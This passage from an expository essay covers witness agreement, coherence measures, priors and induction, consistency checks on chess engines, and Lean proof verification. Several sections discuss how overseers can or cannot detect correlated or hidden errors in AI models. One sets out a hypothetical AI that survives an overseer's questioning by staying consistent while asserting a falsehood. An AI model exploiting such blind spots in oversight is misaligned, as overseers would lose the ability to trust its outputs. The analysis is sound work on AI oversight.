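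| How the five reports arose | Odds multiplied by | Probability that John is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, each 1.5 times likelier if John is guilty | 7.6 | 46% |
| One such report and four copies of it | 1.5 | 14% |
| Names picked at random | 1 | 10% |

The transcript would be the same in all three cases, with five statements that agree perfectly. To choose between 46%, 14% and 10%, the court has to know how the witnesses came by their stories. Even at 46%, John is more likely innocent than guilty, and the court would need eleven independent witnesses of this quality to bring the probability of guilt above 90%.

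Lewis recognised that each report must have some credibility of its own. BonJour thought this unnecessary, and argued that enough agreement between independent witnesses would leave truth-telling as the only explanation. Michael Huemer in 1997, and Erik Olsson more generally in 2002, showed that Lewis was right under the usual definition of independence. On this definition, once we know whether the claim is true, one witness's report gives no further information about another's. If a single report leaves the probability of the claim unchanged, that report is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. It therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and so does any number of independent reports like it.

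Agreement among witnesses suggests that they knew something only if there was already some chance that they did, and that chance gives each report a little weight on its own. In the example, five independent reports naming John raise the probability that any particular witness recognised the culprit from about 5% to about 15%. BonJour's view that agreement can support reports with no weight of their own is understandable, because five people who pick from ten names at random have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of all picking the same one. Anyone who heard them agree would suspect that they knew something or had settled on a name beforehand.

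### The impossibility results

Among reports from equally good witnesses, the more coherent ones might still be more likely to be correct. To test this, philosophers have proposed numerical measures of coherence. David Glass and Olsson use the overlap between two claims, P(A and B) / P(A or B). Tomoji Shogenji uses P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)). If two witnesses both name John, the overlap is 1 however many suspects there are. Shogenji's measure is higher when the claim they agree on is less probable, so it is 10 if there are ten equally likely suspects and 2 if there are two.

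Coherentists want a measure of coherence that is *truth-conducive*, meaning that a more coherent set of reports is always more likely to be true when the witnesses are independent, each report has some credibility, and the witnesses' reliability is held fixed. Even under these favourable conditions, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, proved that no measure is truth-conducive if it is based only on probabilities of the reported claims and not on the witnesses' reliability.

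Olsson's theorem concerns two witnesses who make the same claim. In a small example of the difficulty, each witness either knows the culprit or picks a name at random, and both name John. The table gives the probability that John is guilty.

| Chance that each witness knows | Ten suspects | Two suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | 69% |
| 50% | 93% | 90% |

The claim is more probable with two suspects than with ten if the witnesses are poor, but less probable if they are better. Shogenji's measure ranks the case with ten suspects higher either way, so it is wrong when the witnesses are poor. A measure with the opposite ranking would be wrong when they are better. The overlap measure avoids the problem only by giving both cases the same value. Olsson concluded that no measure is both truth-conducive and informative about such cases.

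Bovens and Hartmann compare sets of three claims, also holding fixed the prior probability that all the claims in a set are true. Suppose that three witnesses each report one claim about a burglary, and three others each report one claim about a fire. For each event, the prior probability that all three claims are true is 10%. For the burglary, there is also a 20% chance that exactly two are true and a 70% chance that none is. For the fire, there is a 90% chance that exactly one is true.

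If each witness is twice as likely to report a claim when it is true as when it is false, the probability that all three claims are true rises to 35% for the burglary and 31% for the fire. If each is ten times as likely, it rises to 83% for the burglary and 92% for the fire. The order reverses because good witnesses seldom make even one mistake, and the fire reports go wrong only if there are at least two mistakes, while one is enough for the burglary reports. A coherence measure that ignores reliability ranks the sets the same way in both cases, so if it ranks one set above the other, it must be wrong in one case. Bovens and Hartmann's definition also rules out a tie, because it requires a set that is at least as coherent as another to be at least as probable, so tied sets would have to be equally probable.

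Some philosophers accept these results and look for other uses of coherence. Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that higher coherence usually goes with higher probability on almost all the established measures. Olsson and Stefan Schubert showed that, on some measures, higher coherence makes it more likely that the witnesses are reliable, at least in a standard case. Schubert later proved that this does not hold in general for any measure.

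Others question the assumptions. Huemer now prefers a different definition of independence, under which agreement between individually worthless reports can, but need not, raise the probability of a claim. Igor Douven and Wouter Meijs, among others, would hold more things fixed in the comparison. Olsson warns in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that holding too much fixed makes coherence truth-conducive by definition. Lydia McGrew suggests asking how well the evidence as a whole supports a hypothesis. This seems the most useful reply for a court because it brings back the information about the witnesses that the measures leave out.

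### Agreement among language models

People who use language models often rely on agreement the way Lewis relied on testimony. They ask one model the same question many times and take the most common answer, or they ask several models. Agreement is weaker evidence the more often the answers would also agree on an error.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly is like questioning the same witness repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which OpenAI's gpt-4.1 answered each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Agreement predicted correctness for every model and benchmark in the study, but only weakly. The answers from gpt-4.1 were more consistent than those from the smaller gpt-4.1-mini,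 but no more accurate.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error *self-consistent* if 15 further samples all repeat it. Comparing samples cannot expose such an error. The problem persists in newer models that reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of the open model Qwen3, which can answer with or without written reasoning, on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when the model reasoned. For the larger model on GPQA Diamond, the probability of a match rose from 61% to 74%. Reasoning also made wrong answers less frequent, and the two effects roughly cancelled, so majority voting helped about as much with reasoning as without it.

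*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern when known medical mistakes were presented in varied clinical situations. After controlling for medical knowledge, more self-consistent models repeated the mistakes more often. Within a single model, however, self-consistency on a topic did not predict how vulnerable it was to mistakes on that topic.

Different models are more like separate witnesses, but they learn from much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A plausible wrong option could produce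 this pattern without any copying between models, but the shared errors would still make a majority vote less reliable.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions such a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli scored them against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics then gives the equivalent number of independent votes:

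9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. As a rough comparison, nine independent witnesses of the kind who accused John would raise his probability of guilt from 10% to 81%, while two would raise it to 20%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found even more overlap in numerical estimates, with 30 answers from different small models worth about 1.65 independent ones. Errors in the answer key could also produce this overlap, but removing the suspect questions changed the result little.

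Agreement was still informative in Kohli's experiment. The panel was right on 72% of all items and on 90.9% of those where it was unanimous. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right on 99.99% of the unanimous items. Someone who knows the 90.9% figure can tell how much to trust a unanimous verdict on similar questions, but Kohli needed the human judgments to calculate that figure.

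A majority vote can discard correct answers that some models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Comparing models two at a time can also understate how often all of them fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on competition mathematics and found that all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine the rate of joint failure.

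An overseer can use consistency checks to find some of the errors that models share, but not all of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) works out the limit for two models that each judge pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and the overseer can tell without knowing any arithmetic. If both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers are consistent but wrong. Suppose that both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs out of 100, and that in 6 of these they both accept the true one as well. The check then proves 6 shared errors. It does not prove the other 4, because in each of those pairs at least one model's answers are consistent.

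Gorbett and colleagues prove that without labels, or assumptions about which claims are true, no further statistic can raise this guaranteed minimum. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" within a pair turns agreement on the truth into agreement on an error without changing the models' answers. In tests with 15 open models, after a correction for their tendency to say yes, the check proved 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their written answers, depending on the dataset.

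Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. They found that pairing models from different families, rather than the same family, lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. Two models can accept the same false claim by coincidence even if their errors are independent, so the models' accuracy matters as well as their diversity.

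The same researchers also trained a detector on labelled examples to find shared errors among claims that two models both accepted. On familiar kinds of question, it ranked a shared error above a correct agreement about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On datasets new to it, it did so between 64% and 66% of the time.

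## Symmetry and simplicity rules that select one set of probabilities

The calculation about John and the five witnesses began by giving each of ten suspects a 10% chance of guilt. The laws of probability do not require this, and a court that started John at 1% or 50% would be just as coherent. A *prior* is a probability distribution held before the evidence comes in, and philosophers call the question of how to choose one the *problem of the priors*.

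The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* describes a disagreement among philosophers over which priors are rational. Subjectivists accept any coherent prior, while objectivists add further rules of rationality, the most ambitious of which leave only one prior for a given problem. Like the ban on certainty, a rule that gives a contingent claim a probability of 50% is not a logical constraint, because the claim's truth value is always 1 or 0.

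### The principle of indifference

The oldest such rule is the *principle of indifference*, which John Maynard Keynes named in 1921 while criticising it. If exactly one of n alternatives is true and the evidence favours none of them, each has probability 1/n. Someone who knows only that a die is a cube should therefore give each face 1/6.

In *Statistical and Inductive Probability*, Carnap (1955) adds a second person, who knows that the die is heavily loaded but not which face it favours. The principle still gives each face a probability of 1/6, although this person is sure that the faces will not come up equally often. Carnap defends this by arguing that it would be arbitrary to bet on one face over another. The probabilities describe what the person knows, so they would be the same whichever face the load favoured.

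The principle gives conflicting probabilities when people divide the alternatives in different ways. Carnap's example is an urn in which every ball is blue, red or yellow. If the alternatives are "blue" and "not blue", the first ball has a 1/2 chance of being blue, which leaves 1/4 each for red and yellow. Starting with "red" and "not red" gives red 1/2 and blue 1/4.

Using the finest division doesn't help with continuous quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes a factory that makes cubes with edges of up to one foot. The chance that the next cube has an edge of at most half a foot is 1/2 if every length is equally likely, 1/4 if every face area is, and 1/8 if every volume is.

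The philosopher Roger White blames the judgements of equal support in such a paradox rather than the principle of indifference. He argues that these judgements already contradict each other, so at least one of them must be mistaken. Shackel, in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, finds only two strategies for resolving such paradoxes, which are to separate one question into several or to show that it has a single answer.

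The physicist Edwin Jaynes took the second route and looked for distributions that stay the same when someone restates the problem in an equivalent form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* reports that, if a square's side is known only to be between 1 and 4 centimetres, this method gives a 1/2 chance that the side is less than 2 centimetres. The ranges 1 to 2 and 2 to 4 get equal weight because each is a doubling. Using area instead gives the same answer, because the corresponding ranges, 1 to 4 and 4 to 16 square centimetres, are both quadruplings. But a machine that cuts every length in the range equally often would produce a side under 2 centimetres only a third of the time, so someone has to observe a particular machine to find out which figure is right for it.

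### Maximum entropy

Jaynes also extended indifference to cases where some information is available, through the principle of *maximum entropy*. The principle selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what is known. *Entropy* is −Σ p log p, summed over the alternatives, and it is higher when the probability is more evenly spread. If nothing is known beyond a finite list of alternatives, the principle gives them equal probabilities.

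Suppose someone knows only that a football team averages 2 points a match, with 3 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The team might win two thirds of its matches and lose the rest, or win half and draw half. The maximum entropy rule selects a 58% chance of a win, 25% of a draw and 17% of a loss. Only the average came from the team's results, and the rule supplied the rest. If the team never draws, the 25% is wrong, and only more results can show this.

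*Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Williamson and Landes, 2013) describes a version of objective Bayesianism with three norms. Beliefs should be probabilities, they should match the evidence about physical probabilities, and they should otherwise be spread sufficiently evenly over the basic propositions the person can express. The second norm requires evidence, and the third depends on the person's language.

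### Carnap's logical probability

Rudolf Carnap made the most systematic attempt to derive prior probabilities from logic. He treated probability as partial implication. Evidence fully implies a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every world where the evidence is true. If the hypothesis is true in only some of those worlds, the degree of support is its conditional probability given the evidence. Calculating that probability requires a weight for each world, and Carnap compared two ways of assigning these weights.

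Suppose someone will draw three balls from an urn, each red or blue. We can treat each of the eight possible sequences of colors as a world. One rule gives every sequence the same weight. The other rule divides the weight equally among the possible numbers of reds (0, 1, 2 or 3), then divides each share equally among the sequences with that number.

| Sequence | Equal weight on sequences | Equal weight on counts |
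|---|---|---|
| Three reds | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Two reds and a blue, in any of three orders | 1/8 each | 1/12 each |
| One red and two blues, in any of three orders | 1/8 each | 1/12 each |
| Three blues | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Before any draw, both rules give red a probability of 1/2 on each draw. If the first two balls are red, only two sequences remain: three reds, and two reds followed by a blue. Under the first rule these have equal weight, so the third ball is red with probability 1/2. Under the second, the probability is

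(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4.

Each rule selects one distribution from the coherent set, but neither selects a world, because both give all eight sequences some probability before the draws begin. Only the second rule's forecast for the third ball changes with the earlier draws, and the direction depends on the colors drawn. Two blues would have lowered the probability of red to 1/4.

Carnap preferred equal weight on counts because he thought any reasonable method must let us learn from experience. *On Inductive Logic* (1945) shows that equal weight on sequences gives the next object a 1/2 chance of having a property, whether all or none of the 100 objects already examined had it. Carnap attributed equal weight on sequences to Wittgenstein and to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. He also conceded that his own rule could be justified only by its consequences, not by anything immediately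 recognisable in its definition.

The probability of a third red after two reds depends on where the draws come from. If a fair coin decides each colour, it is 1/2. If the urn holds three balls and every number of reds is equally likely, it is 3/4. For the top three cards of a shuffled pack, a third red is slightly less likely after two reds, because only 24 of the remaining 50 cards are red. A rule for learning from experience therefore includes a substantive constraint about the source of the experience.

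Physicists have faced the same choice. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states. If the particles are treated as distinct, like numbered balls, there are four arrangements, and weighting them equally gives a 1/4 chance that both are in the first state. If only the number in each state counts, there are three arrangements and the chance is 1/3. If two particles cannot share a state, the chance is zero. The principle of indifference cannot determine which of these patterns real particles follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, photons follow the second and electrons the third, while no known particles follow the first.

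### New colours and a continuum of methods

Carnap's rule also depends on how finely the language describes the balls. If the language distinguishes dark blue from light blue, there are ten possible combinations of counts instead of four, so three reds have an initial weight of 1/10 instead of 1/4. After two reds, the probability of a third falls from 3/4 to 3/5, although the balls and the observations are the same.

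Carnap avoided the contradiction by applying the rule only to the division that includes every property that can be distinguished in the context. This makes the rule consistent, but people who distinguish different shades still get different answers.

In 1952 Carnap published a whole continuum of methods, indexed by a positive number λ (lambda). For two colours, if s₁ of the first s draws were red, the probability that the next is red is

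(s₁ + λ/2) / (s + λ).

A higher λ makes the probabilities change more slowly in response to observations. After two reds, the probability of a third is 95% if λ is 0.2, 75% if λ is 2 (the rule of equal weight on counts), and 55% if λ is 20. As λ increases without limit, the probability approaches 50%, the value given by equal weight on sequences.

Carnap once suggested that people might choose λ as they choose a saw or a car, and replace it if they were unhappy with how it performed. The choice would then depend on experience, and he later favoured a more principled approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* quotes his earlier observation that for any two inductive methods, betting by the first method is more successful than betting by the second in some worlds.

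### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that changing the vocabulary can reverse a prediction. He called a thing *grue* if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald observed so far has been green, and therefore also grue. Someone who describes the emeralds as green and expects the pattern to continue predicts that the next one will be green, while someone who describes them as grue predicts that it will be blue.

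The same trick works on the urn. Call a ball "rue" if it is red and drawn first or second, or blue and drawn third. If the first two balls are red, both are rue. A forecaster who gives equal weight to each possible number of rue balls then assigns a 3/4 chance that the third ball is rue, which means blue. The forecaster who counts red balls and the one who counts rue balls are both coherent, use Carnap's rule, and have seen the same two balls, but the first gives red a 75% chance on the third draw and the second gives it 25%.

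Carnap replied that "grue" mixes a description with a position in time or space, and that inductive logic should start from purely descriptive words such as "green". But someone who grew up with "rue" could call it the basic word and define "red" as "rue on the first two draws and not rue on the third". Goodman's solution favoured words that people had often used in past predictions, so it relies on a contingent fact about the history of language. Carnap regarded the choice of language as a further problem, which his logic did not solve.

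### Short programs

Another response to Goodman is that "all emeralds are green" is simpler than "all emeralds are grue", and that simpler hypotheses deserve more weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed a precise version of this idea in 1964. He represented observations as a sequence of 0s and 1s, and hypotheses as computer programs that print such sequences. A program n bits long gets weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Only programs that print the bits seen so far count toward a prediction. The probability that the next bit is 1 is roughly the share of their total weight that belongs to those that print a 1 next.

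Suppose the first ten bits are all 0. One program prints 0 forever, and another prints ten 0s followed by 1s. If the first is 20 bits long and the second is 30, the first has 1,024 times as much weight, so if we consider only these two programs, the next bit is almost certainly 0. Both programs fit the ten observations perfectly, so the preference between them comes entirely from the prior.

But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes "gruesome" universal machines (machines that can run any computation) on which ten 0s followed by 1s has the shorter program. On such a machine, the odds of 1,024 to 1 could favour the opposite prediction. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) gives a more general proof that the choice of language can overwhelm any finite amount of data, and that no language is privileged.

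Any universal machine can imitate any other, so the lengths of the shortest programs for the same output on two given machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits. But that number can be made arbitrarily large by choosing different machines. Averaging over machines doesn't remove the choice. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) explores priors that spread weight over many machines, and finds that including all the universal ones produces the same class of priors as single machines do.

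Defenders reply that the choice of machine matters less as observations accumulate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents the choice as a problem only for short sequences, and recommends putting existing knowledge, ideally all of science, in front of the sequence so that the prediction hardly depends on the machine. This is a good answer for someone who has that knowledge, but it relies on a very large collection of observations in addition to the simplicity rule.

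No computer can calculate Solomonoff's probabilities exactly, and Neth shows that computable approximations based on different machines do not always converge. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short version of Hilary Putnam's argument for why the ideal cannot be achieved. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence in which each next bit is one that the predictor gave a probability of at most 50%. A computer can generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns it. So every predictor that anyone could use would fail for ever in some fairly orderly world.

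### What a good prior is worth

With a good prior, a forecaster can need much less evidence. Suppose every ball in a large urn is red. With λ at 0.2, a forecaster needs 10 draws to become 99% confident that the next ball is red. With λ at 2 it takes 98 draws, and with λ at 20 it takes 980. But if a fair coin decides each colour, a forecaster with λ at 0.2 who sees two reds will be 95% confident that the third ball is red, and that prediction will be wrong half the time.

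Sterkenburg gives a general bound on how much a poor prior can worsen predictions. A forecast's loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to what happened, so a 50% forecast has a loss of one bit. Several predictors can be combined into one by giving each an initial weight and adjusting the weights as outcomes arrive. On any sequence, the combination's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most −log₂ w, where w is that predictor's initial weight. The extra loss relative to the best predictor is at most one bit if that predictor started with a weight of 1/2, but can reach about 20 bits if it started with one in a million, however long the sequence.

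This is a strong reason to care about priors. However, the weights add up to at most 1, so a prior that favours some patterns has less weight for others. It reduces the evidence needed only if the actual world contains the patterns it favours. Past experience can help identify those patterns, as when a pretrained language model serves as a prior for a new task.

People with different priors can also come to agree. If 700 of 1,000 draws are red, a forecaster with λ at 0.2 gives the next red 70.0%, and one with λ at 20 gives it 69.6%. Subjectivists cite theorems on the merging of opinions, which show that two people can be certain that shared evidence will eventually bring their probabilities together. This may take a very long time, and it requires suitable starting opinions. A forecaster who puts equal weight on every sequence would still give red 50% after the same draws.

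### One rational opinion for each body of evidence

Some philosophers accept the *uniqueness thesis*, that any body of evidence permits exactly one rational opinion about a claim, so two people with the same evidence cannot both be rational if they disagree. *Permissivists* hold that evidence sometimes permits more than one. White has defended uniqueness by asking what would be wrong with taking a pill that produced a belief at random, if the evidence permitted both that belief and its opposite. A permissivist can answer that two scientists may reasonably give different weight to simplicity, even though neither could reasonably adopt a belief from a pill.

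The thesis is stronger than objective Bayesianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Carnap, Jaynes and Jon Williamson, all prominent objective Bayesians, were not committed to it. The thesis can be true even if nobody can state the rule that picks out the single rational opinion.

Suppose that uniqueness is true and that equal weight on counts, in the vocabulary of red and blue, is the one rational rule for the urn. The rule then gives a probability that the third ball is red, based on the first two draws: 3/4 after two reds, 1/2 after one of each colour, and 1/4 after two blues. Someone who knows the rule but has not seen the draws cannot tell which of these cases applies, and gives red 1/2. Two rational people who have seen different draws will disagree.

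Even with the evidence, the one rational opinion can favor a false claim. If the sequence is red, red, blue, everyone who has seen the first two balls must give a 75% probability to the third being red, and they will learn that it is blue only when somebody draws it.

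## Chess and mathematics, where the rules fix the answers

Nobody can work out the colour of the next ball from an urn by reasoning alone, but with enough reasoning anybody could work out who wins a chess position. If both sides play perfectly, each position is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move, and the rules of chess determine which. Nobody knows the value of the starting position, but like the trillionth digit of pi, it is the same in every possible world. (People could have played by different rules, and stalemate has not always been a draw, but then they would have been playing a different game.)

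The proof that logical constraints cannot single out the actual world applies only to contingent claims. Whether White wins from a given chess position with perfect play is not contingent, because the rules of chess settle it. For claims like this, only one complete list of truth values is possible, so logical constraints can in principle rule out all the others. Who will win the next world championship match is still contingent, because the players do not play perfectly.

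### Four checks on a chess engine

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tried out consistency checks on chess engines, which already played far better than any human, as well as on language-model forecasters. They mainly studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Leela scores a position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, from the point of view of the player to move. The true value is always −1, 0 or 1, so a score of 0.4 expresses uncertainty. Humans usually can't tell whether such a score is reasonable, but even a beginner can see that certain pairs of positions must have the same value. The researchers used four checks, each comparing scores from the same player's side:

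- **Forced move:** if a player has only one legal move, playing it does not change the value.
- **Board transformation:** if there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board does not change the value.
- **Position mirroring:** if White and Black swap setups and turns, the value for the player to move stays the same.
- **Recommended move:** playing the move that the engine considers best does not change the value.

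The recommended-move check tests the engine's choice of move as well as its scores. If the scores before and after the move are far apart, the engine has scored one of the two positions wrongly or recommended a bad move.

The researchers used 400,000 positions from a database of real games for most of the checks. Positions without pawns are rare in master games, so they generated 200,000 artificial ones to test board transformations, with the same four pieces on each side. The table shows the share of positions in which Leela's scores differed by more than a given amount.

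| Check | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large disagreements were rare, but in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%), the scores differed by more than a quarter of the whole scale. The rates for board transformations are high partly because the researchers recorded the largest difference among several transformations of each position. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

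More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. Increasing the search from 400 to 3,200 evaluated positions reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, so each doubling removed roughly 30% to 47% of the remaining failures. If that pace continued, a thousandfold reduction would take 11 to 19 doublings.

The researchers also searched for failures with a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered and combined the positions with the largest disagreements. With Leela searching 1,600 positions, random sampling found differences over 0.75 in 0.01% of cases, while three runs of the algorithm found them in 0.08% to 0.2%. A low failure rate on random positions therefore gives little assurance if an opponent can choose the position. Stockfish, a leading engine with a different search method, also failed each of the four checks on some positions.

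### Working back from the end of the game

An engine that scores every position 0 passes all four checks perfectly. It would do better than Leela on every row of the table, even though its scores carry no information about the positions.

Two further constraints expose it. One is that finished games must have the right scores: −1 for a player who is in checkmate and 0 for a draw. The other is that the value of an unfinished position must equal the value of the best available move. After a move it is the opponent's turn, and a win for the opponent is a loss for the player, so the sign changes:

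value of a position = the largest value of −(value of the next position), over all legal moves.

A much smaller game shows how these constraints work together. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the pile is empty, the player to move has just lost, so the value is −1. A player facing one or two counters can take them all, so those positions have value 1. With three counters, either move leaves the opponent in a winning position, so the value is −1. The table extends these values to six counters and adds two other lists of scores.

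| Counters left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the last counter wins | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Taking the last counter loses | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every position scores 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three lists obey the best-move rule wherever a move is possible, but they differ in the score for an empty pile. Once we set that score to −1, only the top list fits both the rule and the score. Working from the end of a game to its beginning in this way is called *backward induction*.

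It works for chess because every game must end. A game is drawn once each player has made 75 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the players eventually run out of captures and pawn moves. A "position" must therefore include whatever history the drawing rules refer to. Suppose two lists of values met both constraints but disagreed somewhere. Among the positions where they disagree, take one with the fewest moves left in its longest possible continuation. The lists agree on every position that can follow it, so the best-move rule gives it the same value in both, which is a contradiction. Exactly one list therefore meets both constraints. This argument would fail if games could go on forever, because two positions that led only to each other could have any values x and −x.

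The scores of finished games serve the same purpose here as resolved questions do for a forecaster. But the rules of chess determine these scores, so nobody has to observe anything to obtain them.

### Why an overseer can only sample

Chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need more than ten billion billion years to get through them all. Programmers have used backward induction to build complete tables for endings with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, but the artificial positions in the 2023 tests had at least eight.

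An overseer can check the best-move rule on a sample of positions, but even a very low failure rate would not show that the scores are accurate. Suppose the counter game starts with up to 1,000 counters, and an engine correctly scores the empty pile −1 but scores every other pile 0. The rule fails for piles of one and two counters, where the player can win at once. It holds for every larger pile, because the scores being compared are all 0. The engine passes 998 of 1,000 checks even though its scores for all 1,000 piles are wrong. An overseer who checked 100 of these piles at random would miss both failures 81% of the time.

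If a random sample of 400,000 chess positions produced no failures, the overseer could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 130,000 positions of that kind break the rule. But a few failures near the end of the game can make the scores wrong everywhere else, as in the counter game. Fluri and colleagues warn against fully trusting a future model just because it passes simple checks.

### Proof is more than the absence of contradiction

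When there are too many cases to check one by one, mathematicians prove general statements about them. In a proof checker such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes a claim and its proof in a formal language. A fairly small program called the *kernel* then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the axioms are true and the kernel works correctly, the claim is true.

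This is much stronger than a long search that finds nothing wrong. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says where a certain function can equal zero, and it has consequences for how the prime numbers are spread out. Computers had checked more than ten trillion of these zeros without finding an exception, but there are infinitely many. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof, produced with AI, as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean.)

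A result by the logician Kurt Gödel shows that even a guarantee that no contradiction will ever turn up would not be enough. Mathematicians call a set of axioms consistent if nobody can derive a contradiction from it, which is a weaker condition than being true in some possible world. Gödel proved in 1931 that the usual axioms of arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency, if they are consistent. He did this by encoding derivations as numbers, so that "Arithmetic is inconsistent" becomes the claim that some number encodes a derivation of 0 = 1 from the axioms.

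Suppose we add to the axioms of arithmetic the claim that some number encodes a derivation of 0 = 1 from those axioms. If the enlarged set led to a contradiction, the original axioms would refute the added claim and so prove their own consistency. Gödel showed that they cannot do this if they are consistent. So if arithmetic is consistent, the enlarged set is consistent too, even though the added claim is false, because no ordinary number encodes such a derivation.

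An AI system that asserted only what follows from the enlarged axioms would never contradict itself, however long an overseer questioned it. If the overseer asked whether 1 encodes the derivation, the system would say no, and likewise for 2, 3 and every other number the overseer named. Yet it would still assert that some number does, and that this number is larger than any already named. The overseer could expose the problem by asking for a proof from the usual axioms, because none exists.

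Lean can list the axioms behind a proof, so an auditor would notice an extra one. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) listed the axioms behind a proof that Anthropic's model Claude produced and found only Lean's three standard ones.

The choice of axioms also limits what proof checking can settle. If arithmetic is consistent, the usual axioms cannot prove that it is. Stronger axioms can, but they cannot prove their own consistency either. So a given set of axioms leaves some questions open, even though those questions have the same answers in every possible world.

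### Does the formal statement mean what people intended?

A proof checker establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms. What people meant by the original question is a contingent fact about them, and somebody has to compare the formal statement with that meaning. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe an AI system that translated the deliberately wrong algebra "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" into Lean. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. But the system declared x to be a natural number, and no natural number makes 3ˣ equal 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false conclusion became provable. In another experiment they cite, Lean accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level statements, but only 60.5% of all the translations were faithful.

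Translating software into a formal description has similar risks. When researchers asked Claude to describe formally how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it essentially reproduced the published description of the general method Etcd uses. According to Tolmach and Klaus, the result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd, just as the story of the hanged bishop was coherent but not about its supposed subject.

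People guarded against this with the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement in Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. For the invariant subspace problem, the auditors had to check that the theorem was about a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles. The problem asks whether every operator of a certain type on such a space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the one containing only zero, into itself. Claude's counterexample shows that the answer is no. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for the more general Banach spaces, so a theorem about those would not have settled the question. Go Check Yourself traced each definition in the formal statement and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces.

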